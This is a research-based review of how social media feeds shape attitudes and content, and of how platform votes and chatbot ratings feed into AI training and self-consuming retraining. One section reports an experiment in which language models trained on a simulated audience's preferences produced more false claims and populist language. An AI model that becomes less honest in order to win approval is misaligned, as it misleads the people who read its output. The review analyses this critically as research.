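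In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds as they loaded. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, and the treatment then ran for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for the treatment group, which reduced the number they saw by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra flagged posts that matched the user's politics, which raised the number they saw by 23%. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

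The day after the study ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers estimate that each change is equivalent to at least three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the American parties. In surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness and the second group reported more, but these effects had faded by the final survey. The researchers did not check whether the change in warmth lasted beyond a day.

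Oddly, a 23% increase had about as large an effect as a 91% reduction. The extra posts may have been more noticeable, or the true effects may differ in size, since the margins of error run from almost zero to more than four degrees.

Three years of the national rise is roughly 0.08 standard deviations, well above the smallest effect the Facebook experiments could have detected, so low precision doesn't explain why they found nothing. A more likely reason is that they removed less hostile content than the X experiment did. Uncivil posts made up only about 3% of the Facebook feed, so halving them removed about 1.5% of it. On X, flagged posts made up about 10.6% of what participants saw, and the extension removed nearly all of them. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly says that changing the political slant of a feed often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable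 effect.

This experiment is also consistent with the finding that X's own algorithm left affective polarization unchanged. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts can change feelings, but they used a ranking they designed themselves and studied people whose feeds already contained a fair amount of politics. Whether a company's ranking has the same effect depends on how many more hostile posts it shows than the alternative would.

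### What YouTube recommends, and to whom

Much of the worry about YouTube concerns "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead viewers to ever more extreme videos. Testing this requires knowing what a viewer would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts (bots) to estimate this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories, most of them heavy in far-right videos, from a large panel of American web users. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three picked only from YouTube's recommendations.

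On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 of these, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar next to the video, though a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

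Other researchers have used automated accounts to argue that YouTube directs right-wing users towards extreme videos. Both findings can be true, because recommendations can be quite partisan and still be milder than what the same person would otherwise have watched.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between the real person's viewing and the recommendations as a measure of the person's own preference. This measure is unreliable in a feedback loop. If YouTube had drawn someone into far-right videos two years earlier, that person would now seek them out, and the whole habit would be counted as the viewer's own preference. YouTube also changed its recommender substantially in 2019, so an experiment from 2023 can't test the earlier version. The result is good evidence against the claim that today's recommendations keep pushing viewers towards extremes, but weak evidence about where viewers'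 preferences came from.

Measuring changes in opinion requires people rather than bots. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. In the balanced version, two of the four videos on each list took the same side as the last one watched, compared with three in the slanted version.

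Opinions hardly changed after an average of about 23 minutes of viewing. The clearest exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative. The fourth experiment, which assigned people to sequences of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, didn't show large effects either.

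But the slanted lists changed people's viewing only slightly. They raised the share of chosen videos on the viewer's own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, or about a quarter to a half of one video out of the four each person chose. The first video, which the researchers picked, had a larger effect on moderates' opinions, so a short session could change minds if the difference in content was big enough. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small group of vulnerable viewers.

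### When everyone's feed changes

The experiments on Facebook and X changed the feeds of only a small fraction of each platform's users. Users in Facebook's chronological group still saw posts by friends with algorithmic feeds, which had influenced what those friends read and shared. The treatment groups were also too small to give people a reason to change what they posted. If these indirect effects are large, experiments on individuals will underestimate the effect of changing a platform's ranking for everyone.

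*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fits a model to retweets of politicians and news outlets on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. When the researchers simulated a chronological feed for all users, people's retweets spread over more accounts and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more, in every month examined. Engagement fell modestly.

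These changes in who hears whom are compatible with the Facebook experiments, which found no effect on attitudes. The model leaves out a lot, though. It takes the posts as given, so politicians and newspapers don't respond to the new ranking. It also assumes that users never retweet an account they hadn't retweeted the month before, which excludes the kind of new connection that may explain the results on X.

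### Opinions and tastes

People's political opinions can change without changing what they want to see, and vice versa. Someone could come to oppose the Trump investigations and still want the same mix of football and cooking videos, or develop a craving for political arguments without changing a single opinion. The surveys would detect changes in opinion but not changes in what people want to see, which the models of drifting taste mainly describe.

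The evidence on tastes is indirect. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, people who saw fewer posts from like-minded sources reacted to a larger share of the ones they still saw. This could be because they were less bored with such posts, as in the models where people tire of whatever they see most. The result doesn't suggest that people lose interest in like-minded posts when they see fewer of them. But moving these posts down the feed probably left only the most appealing ones in view, which would raise the reaction rate without any change in taste.

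The new follows on X also have two possible explanations. People on a chronological feed rarely see strangers' posts, so the algorithm may have helped some users find accounts they would always have liked. Or weeks of seeing activists' posts may have made them want more. Either way, the follow changes what they see from then on and gives the recommender a stronger signal that they want those posts. None of these experiments ended by showing both groups the same random posts, the test that could distinguish between the two explanations.

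## How does a feed change what gets made?

A feed can also change what people see by changing what creators make. Suppose a woman who films bicycle repairs posts a calm tutorial and a rant about badly designed brakes, and the rant reaches ten times as many people. If she makes only rants from then on, viewers who would have preferred more tutorials can't choose them, even though nobody's taste has changed. The records of viewers' reactions don't show this loss.

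Creators adapt their work to the feed. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) cites reports that musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and the way Spotify pays them.

### Learning from likes

Some of the most detailed evidence that feedback changes what people post concerns moral outrage. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) counted a tweet as outraged if the user responded to a perceived moral wrong with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted to punish them. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of them had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about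 a passenger whom United Airlines had removed by force from an overbooked plane.

When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The researchers adjusted for how much the user tweeted, their number of followers, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets. The link was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

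This part of the research is observational, and Brady and colleagues don't claim it shows cause and effect. They also found that users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict. But people who are often outraged may choose to follow more extreme accounts.

Two experiments tested the causal claim, each with 120 people. Participants first scrolled through 12 real tweets from what they believed was their new network. For some, three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the others none did. In each of 30 rounds, they then chose to post either a tweet expressing outrage or a neutral one and saw how many likes it received.

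In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average. People who had seen the neutral feed at first favoured neutral tweets, by about 1.7 to 1, but their odds of choosing outrage rose by roughly 10% a round. People who had seen the outraged feed favoured outrage from the start, by about 5 to 1, and their odds rose by only about 4% a round. They seem to have relied less on likes because they had already learned from the feed what was normal.

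The second experiment gave the neutral group more likes for neutral tweets instead, and those participants learned to post more neutral tweets. This suggests that people were responding to the likes rather than discovering a taste for outrage. However, participants had an incentive to collect likes and chose between ready-made tweets, so the experiments can't show how much likes matter in ordinary life. The experiments also measured what participants posted, not how angry they felt.

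A post's likes depend partly on how many people the recommender shows it to. Brady and colleagues point out that a company that ranks posts by engagement can therefore encourage outrage without intending to. In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) similarly argue that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are false. They report that rewarding accuracy can reduce misinformation without lowering engagement.

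### Ranking as a selection environment

Ranking by engagement may change the whole supply of posts, Clementson argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a November 2026 commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Clementson describes such ranking as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, the people who post learn which ones spread, and if enough of them learn the same lesson, the mix available to everyone gradually shifts.

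Clementson argues that this explains how ranking could do serious harm even though experiments on viewers' opinions have had mixed results. Those experiments compared users who drew on the same supply of posts, so they couldn't detect a change in that supply.

Selection could change what gets made even if nobody changes how they write. Suppose there are 50 calm accounts and 50 angry ones, and low readership leads 10% of the calm accounts to quit each month but only 5% of the angry ones. After a year, about 14 calm accounts and 27 angry ones remain, so the angry share has risen from half to about two-thirds.

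The commentary proposes this account but doesn't test it. Brady and colleagues' experiments support one part of it, that people learn from feedback. Zaman and colleagues measured a rise in the political share of posts by Facebook pages after the 2018 ranking change. Clementson's argument predicts this kind of shift in supply, but the data don't show that creators' learning caused it. A better test would change the ranking for everyone in some randomly chosen countries and compare what people posted there with what people posted elsewhere.

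Selection can still leave content varied, because once most creators are chasing the same audience, some may do better by serving another.

### When creators specialise

Jagadeesan and colleagues turn this choice into a mathematical model. The recommender multiplies a user's list of numbers by each item's, as X's software does, and shows the user the single item with the highest score. Each producer makes one item, p. The direction of p is its genre, such as a particular mix of cycling and baking, and its length ‖p‖ is its quality. A producer earns

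profit = (number of users who are shown the item) − ‖p‖^β,

where β, which is at least 1, determines how steeply costs rise with quality. Doubling the quality multiplies the cost by 2^β.

Suppose one user cares only about cycling and another only about baking. A cycling video at (1, 0) scores 1 with the cyclist and costs 1 to make. A video at (1, 1), perhaps about baking snacks for long rides, scores 1 with both users. Its vector has length √2, so it costs 2^(β/2). If β is 1, that is about 1.4, less than the 2 it would cost to make two specialised videos. If β is 4, the mixed video costs 4, so making two specialised videos is cheaper. The costs are equal when β is 2.

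This is also the point at which producers in the model start to specialise. For two equally large groups of users whose tastes are an angle θ apart, the threshold is

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ).

The threshold is 2 when the two groups' tastes are 90 degrees apart, 4 at 60 degrees, and about 15 at 30 degrees, so the more alike the audiences are, the steeper costs must be before anyone specialises. Below the threshold, every producer makes the same genre, a compromise between the two groups, while above it producers spread out over many genres. The number of producers doesn't affect the threshold.

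Specialising also makes production more profitable. When all producers make the same genre, they compete on quality until profits reach zero. When two producers serve the cyclist and the baker and β is above 2, each wins one user on average and spends 2/β. If β is 4, half of their income is profit. Viewers get items closer to their tastes, but Jagadeesan and colleagues note that weaker competition may lower quality.

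When the model was applied to 100,000 film ratings by 943 people, specialisation became more likely as the recommender used more numbers to describe each person's taste. That engineering decision could therefore affect how varied new films are, although the calculation used only viewers' ratings and no data on how filmmakers behave.

"Quality" in this model means whatever raises the recommender's estimate of an item's value to users. If angry replies raise that estimate, producers will invest in provoking them. The model is much simpler than a real platform because it assumes that the recommender knows everyone's tastes exactly and that those tastes never change. It also finds where competition could settle without describing how producers would get there.

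Generative AI makes many kinds of content cheaper to produce. In the model, cutting the cost of every item by the same proportion would not change the threshold, so producers would make better items but not more varied ones. Real creators could also use AI to make a separate version for each audience, but in the model each producer makes only one item.

### Language models that learn from an audience

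A language model can also learn from an audience's choices, and much faster than a person can. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote competing versions of each text, and 20 people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

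Another model, GPT-4o, compared the texts with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles to look for false claims. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference to the audience.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Texts with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
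| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Llama's rate on the same task fell by 29%, although Llama also became more popular. Populist language in campaign statements rose by two to three percentage points in both models, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts rose by less than half a percentage point.

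El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. Some of the false claims were small. Where an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, a trained model wrote 80. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Specific details probably make a text more appealing, and the simulated people judged only the texts in front of them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up details.

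They interpret the results as a bargain in which a model gains an audience by becoming less honest, but dishonesty seems to have contributed little. About 3 more in every 100 of Qwen's social media posts were false. Even if each of those posts had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, they would account for only about 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain in win rate. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, so a developer who filtered out false posts might lose very little of the audience.

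The harms also depended on how the simulated people were described. The main experiment used biographies. When El and Zou instead used age, income and other demographic facts, training still made the messages more appealing to the audience, and misrepresentation in sales and populism in campaign statements still rose. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

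Human participants judged only the sales pitches. They preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that a simulated audience can predict which pitches people like, but it doesn't show that the same holds for politics or news. El and Zou also trained each model against a fixed audience rather than letting rivals adapt to one another over many rounds, so they didn't test the "race to the bottom" they warn about.

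### Feeds of AI-generated video

In autumn 2025, Meta and OpenAI both had new feeds of AI-generated videos. Meta's was called Vibes. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asked whether TikTok's format could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot. OpenAI announced its Sora app on 30 September in *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the risk at the launch. In a passage Messina quoted on Product Hunt, Altman described a bad outcome in which everyone gets sucked into an "RL-optimized slop feed" (RL is reinforcement learning). One stated aim was for most users to feel, looking back over six months, that Sora had improved their lives. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) later described a ranking that favoured creativity and active participation over passive scrolling, and that users could steer by saying what they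 were in the mood for. These statements of intent don't show how people experienced the feed.

Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. OpenAI closed it because it used too much computing power, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026). The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company may bring it back.

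It is less clear how Vibes is doing, but Meta has continued to invest in AI-made content. In July 2026 it released Pocket, an app in which people use AI to build small games and browse other people's creations in a social feed (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). By late August, Pocket was available across the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*). Meta also released new image and video generators in July. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*, the image generator can draw on Instagram for social context, but this is different from training on how people reacted to the generated images.

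Reactions to an AI-generated feed can influence later videos without retraining, because users can see what did well and ask for something similar. A company could also train the generator to produce videos that get more likes or watch time, much as El and Zou trained their language models. There is no clear public evidence that Meta did this with Vibes or OpenAI with Sora.

An ordinary feed can recommend only videos that already exist, so if nobody has made the video that would hold a particular user's attention longest, the user won't see it. A generator trained on that user's reactions could make that video.

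## How do reactions on platforms become training data for AI models?

Developers have used votes and ratings from online platforms in two stages of training language models. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text, and votes and ratings have helped developers choose that text from a web full of low-quality material. In the second, developers adjust the model towards answers that people prefer, using votes and ratings as records of those preferences.

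### Votes that choose the text

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on a collection of web pages called WebText. Large automatic copies of the web were available, but many of their pages were unintelligible, and sorting them by hand would have been very expensive. Users of Reddit, where people post links and vote them up or down, had already done some of this sorting. OpenAI collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes.

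In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues treat this threshold as a rough sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The filter let through 45 million links, which yielded slightly over 8 million documents after the researchers removed duplicates, Wikipedia pages and some low-quality text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the filter gave better data than unfiltered copies of the web.

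Reddit votes determined which pages GPT-2 learned from, but under the published recipe, a link with 5,000 karma got no more weight than a link with three. *WebText Background*, from the OpenWebText2 project to rebuild GPT-2's training data, praises Reddit for its "decentralized curation". No editor picked the links, but Reddit's ranking strongly influenced which ones people saw and could vote on.

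### Votes that label the better answer

Votes can also replace the hired raters who compare answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2023, Stanford researchers released the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. Both comments in a pair respond to the same question, and a label shows which one voters preferred. The questions come from 18 boards covering subjects from cooking to law.

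A higher score alone doesn't show that readers preferred a comment, because older comments have had longer to collect votes. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the newer comment had the higher score. If a comment from 9 a.m. has 15 points and one from noon has 40, the dataset records a preference for the noon comment. If the scores are reversed, the dataset omits the pair.

The rule corrects for time but not for position on the page. A newer comment that gets two quick votes can move above an older one, and more readers then see it first. The researchers also started from each board's 1,000 highest-scoring posts and required every comment to have at least one upvote, so a good answer that nobody noticed can't appear in the data, even as the lower-scoring comment in a pair.

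Models the team trained on the pairs predicted the voters' preference about 72% of the time, so the votes follow some pattern in the text, though it may not reflect quality. Stanford warns in its description that the preferred comment isn't always the more factual one, and that visible scores influence later votes. A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds data from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. According to Stanford, Anthropic has said that it also collected preferences from Reddit, by a different method, but hasn't published the data.

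### Picks and ratings of a model's own output

Some image and video generators now let users react to output directly by picking one of several versions. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, write that services such as Pika Labs train their next models only on the versions users pick. They say this in the introduction to a mathematical paper, which is weaker evidence than a company's own account.

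Chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and public comparison sites show visitors two models' answers and ask which is better. A vote on such a site is already in the form required to train a reward model. Developers probably train on some of these votes, but they mostly don't disclose how much.

### What companies' policies allow

The three large chatbot companies let users with personal accounts opt out of having their chats used for training, but at OpenAI and Google, rating an answer can override that choice.

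| Company | Personal chats | How to refuse | After a thumbs up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on them by default | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone", or use Temporary Chat | May train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out |
| Google | Trains on them while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn that setting off, or use temporary chats | May use the rating and the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |
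| Anthropic | Trains on them if the user's setting allows it | Turn that setting off, or use incognito chats | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |

The rule about ratings is in the help-centre version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Another version, dated 13 March 2026, has the same opt-out and excludes business customers' data by default. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans.

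Human reviewers read some Gemini chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (questions and answers dated 5 May 2026). Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. In March 2025, Gemini's activity setting was on by default for adults.

In 2025, Anthropic changed its policy on using chats to train its models. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice, which they had to make by 8 October to keep using its chatbot, Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users enabled it. Both descriptions are fair, since everyone had to choose, but users who didn't want their chats used now had to refuse. Anthropic keeps chats for five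 years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Even if the user refuses, Anthropic may train its safety models on chats flagged in safety reviews, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Users still control the setting under the July 2026 policy, according to the summary in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

Meta trains on public posts as well as chats. It said in 2023 that its training data included public Facebook and Instagram posts. It delayed doing the same in Europe in 2024 after Ireland's data protection regulator intervened, Cyprus Mail (2025) reported. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced that it would train on adults' public posts and comments in the EU, and on people's questions to its chatbot, unless they filled in an objection form. Fortune (2025) gave the starting date as 27 May. Hamburg's data protection authority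 (2025) noted that this included old posts, as well as photos and videos. Meta leaves out private messages unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI, an exception it spelled out in March 2026.

X's terms of service of November 2024 let the company train AI models on what users post. Users had noticed that July that the setting allowing this was on by default, so they had to turn it off to refuse. By April 2025, the Irish regulator was looking into both X and Google, according to Cyprus Mail. Reddit sells access to its users' posts. In its February 2024 filing for a stock market listing, it reported data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total.

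These documents establish what companies may do and, in OpenAI's case, that ChatGPT does learn from conversations. They say much less about reactions. Meta's European announcement covers posts and comments but doesn't mention using likes or shares to choose among them. Meta and X both have the engagement data to select training text this way, but any claim that they do is a guess.

### How rank changes attention

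Users can only upvote items they see. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports that Reddit at the time showed only the top 200 comments by default, although popular posts often drew thousands.

Position also matters among the items people do see. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, the feed logged-out visitors see. Each screenshot had ten posts, and participants chose one to three they would like to read. The researchers rotated the order so that different people saw the same post in different places.

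Participants picked the top post on about 36% of screens and the posts in the lower half on about 23%. Chan and colleagues describe this as roughly 40% less engagement, but that figure refers to odds. The number of picks fell by about a third. Only 27 of the 585 participants said a post's position had influenced them.

In the experiment, a post's rank had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people found it, so a post near the top could collect more votes without anyone thinking more highly of it. But the experiment measured what people chose to read, not how they voted. The two may be similar on Reddit, since Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which 73% of voted-on posts got their votes from people who hadn't read the content.

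### How early votes change later ones

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of a single vote on an unnamed news discussion site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they gave a random upvote to 4,049 new comments and a random downvote to 1,942, and left 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. The random upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote and raised final scores by 25% on average. Downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because enough people countered them with upvotes.

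MIT News reported that the herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. Taylor (2013) writes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that early votes attracted more voters, which could help explain the herding, but that people's opinions of the comments also changed.

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. They checked the scores four days after each random vote and subtracted their own vote. An upvote raised posts' final scores by 11% on average but gave comments no significant gain. A downvote lowered posts' scores by 5% and comments' scores by 37%, so Reddit's users did not correct unfair downvotes as users of the other site had.

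The difference may come from how the sites order comments. Reddit sorts by score, so one downvote can push a new comment below others and out of sight, where nobody will correct the vote. Glenski and Weninger describe the site in the 2013 study as sorting by time alone, so its users were reacting to the visible score. Chan and colleagues found no significant effect from showing scores, but they used posts that were already popular, where a single vote hardly matters.

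### Two equally good answers

A small example shows what this does to a dataset. Suppose a developer keeps every answer with at least three upvotes. Two answers are equally good, but 200 people see one and 2,000 see the other. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view. Let q = 0.0025 be the chance that a viewer upvotes, and suppose that nobody downvotes and that viewers decide independently. With n viewers, the chance of exactly k votes is

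P(k) = C(n, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k viewers out of n. The answer's chance of entering the dataset is 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2).

| Viewers | Expected votes | No votes | One vote | Two votes | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 60.6% | 30.4% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 8.4% | 87.6% |

The second answer has ten times the audience, which makes it about 60 times as likely to get into the training data. The first answer would have the same chance if its viewers voted about ten times as often.

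If herding made every viewer after the first vote 32% more likely to upvote, the two answers' chances of passing would rise to about 2.3% and 94%. The exact threshold matters more than herding. Reddit starts each post at one point, so OpenAI's three-karma threshold may have required only two net votes from other people. In that case, the chances without herding are 9% and 96%. The gap closes when both answers have large audiences, since an answer with 20,000 viewers is almost certain to pass.

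If luck decides which answers get larger audiences, the developer loses many good ones, but over millions of documents those that remain are still a fair sample of what people like. The problem is worse when the ranking consistently favours one kind of content. Suppose a site has equal numbers of jokes and explanations, and readers vote for both at the same rate, but each joke reaches 2,000 people and each explanation 200. The dataset will then contain about 60 jokes for every explanation. A model trained on it would learn to favour jokes because the site showed them to more people, even though readers liked both equally.

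Dividing votes by views, as in the cycling and baking example, would remove much of this bias, although rates from very small audiences would still be unreliable. Outside researchers usually can't do this because they can collect public scores but not the number of people who saw each item. A company that owns both the platform and the model has those numbers.

It is unknown whether any company makes such a correction. The policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta do not specify how much weight a thumbs-up gets relative to a hired rater's judgment, or give any method of correcting for exposure. Chatbot ratings have a similar gap, because users can rate only the answer the model gave, and most never press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. As people post more AI-written text, voters are increasingly choosing among the outputs of earlier models.

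## What survives when a model is retrained on what its owner and its users pick?

When a developer trains a new model on the AI-generated images people picked or the AI-written posts they voted for, the model learns from a selection of its predecessor's output. Researchers call this self-consuming training. It can start with an image generator such as Midjourney, which offers four images for each request and lets the user choose one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, and a model trained on it learns what users liked best among the images Midjourney could already make. Most evidence about the effects of repeating this process many times comes from mathematics and small experiments.

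### Why repeated picking narrows a model

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, describe one round as follows. The current model produces K outputs, a user picks one of them by the Luce rule, and the developer trains the next model to produce outputs in the proportions in which users picked them. If pₜ(x) is the probability that the model produces output x in round t, then

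pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x), with H(x) = E[K · exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + Σ exp(r(xⱼ)))].

Here r is the reward behind users' choices, the sum covers the other K − 1 outputs on display, and E averages over the possible sets of those outputs. H is K times an output's chance of winning, so an output that wins one time in K has an H of 1 and stays as common as before. H increases with an output's reward.

Suppose half of a model's images are sunsets, with a reward of 1, and half are street scenes, with a reward of 0, and users choose between pairs. Half the time, a sunset is paired with another sunset, and users pick it in half of those pairs. The other half of the time, it is paired with a street scene, and users pick it in 73% of those pairs. Overall, users pick it about 62% of the time, so H is 1.23 and sunsets make up 62% of the next model's images. Sunsets make up 93% of images after five rounds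 and 99.7% after ten, though users would still pick a street scene over a sunset 27% of the time.

Larger choices speed this up. An output's share can at most double in one round when users choose between pairs, because H can't exceed K. When users choose from a very large pool, the formula becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)],

and the odds of a sunset grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every round. Sunsets then pass 99% after five rounds.

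After t rounds with large pools, each original probability has been multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(t · r). Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback leads to the same formula. In that method, developers usually subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the original model. Retraining for t rounds on users' picks has the same effect as setting β to 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1, and each further round has the effect of lowering β slightly, without anyone having decided to lower it.

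Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(r), where r is an output's reward, rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average rises quickly while outputs differ a lot in reward, and it stops rising only when all remaining outputs have the same reward, the highest available at the start. Outputs tied for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. How much variety the model loses therefore depends on how finely users distinguish between outputs. For example, if users liked all sunsets equally, the model would keep every kind of sunset.

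The researchers illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. They rewarded images according to how sure a classifier was that they showed an airplane. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 and retrained the model on those. The output collapsed to airplanes. In another run, they rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it detected. They did not intend this reward to favour any class, but some classes steadily crowded out others because the classifier was surer about them.

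### What reference data changes

Developers can also mix in reference data, meaning data from outside the loop, such as human photographs. If a is the share of reference data in each round, then

pₜ₊₁(x) = a · p_ref(x) + (1 − a) · pₜ(x) · H(x).

The first term gives every output a minimum share, whatever the owner and users pick. If reference data make up 10% of each round and half of them are street scenes, street scenes can't fall below 5%. In the large-pool version of the example, sunsets would settle at 92% with 10% reference data and at 67% with 50% reference data.

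Ferbach and colleagues also proved a stronger guarantee, a fixed limit on how far the whole distribution can move from the reference data. It applies only if the reference share is more than (K − 1)/K, which is half when users choose between two images and three-quarters when they choose among four. In their experiment with the classifier's confidence, training on two-thirds real photos kept the classes roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

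### When the owner picks too

Users rarely decide alone what a model is trained on, because its owner also filters the data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game between an Owner and a Public. In each round, the owner selects from the current model's outputs by the Luce rule, using the owner's reward, and the next model trains on that selection. The public then selects from the new model's outputs using a different reward, and its picks join the dataset. The original human data's share of the total shrinks toward zero.

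According to the paper, the outcome depends on whether the owner's and the users' favourites overlap. A side's favourites are the outputs it rewards most highly.

| Favourites of owner and public | What survives in the long run |
|---|---|
| The same | The shared favourites |
| Partly the same | Only the ones they share |
| Entirely different | The owner's favourites, narrowed to those the public likes best |

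In the first case, agreement between the two sides makes variety disappear faster. In the second, the model loses anything that only one side strongly prefers. Falahati and colleagues attribute the result in the third case to a first-mover advantage, which they compare to users choosing from options a platform has already filtered.

A small example tests this last claim. Three outputs start out equally common. The owner likes A best, the public likes B best, and both find C quite good. The last two columns show each output's share after ten rounds with large pools.

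| Output | Owner's reward | Public's reward | If only the owner's picks train the model | If both sides' picks do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 95% | 2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | Under 0.01% | 2% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5% | 96% |

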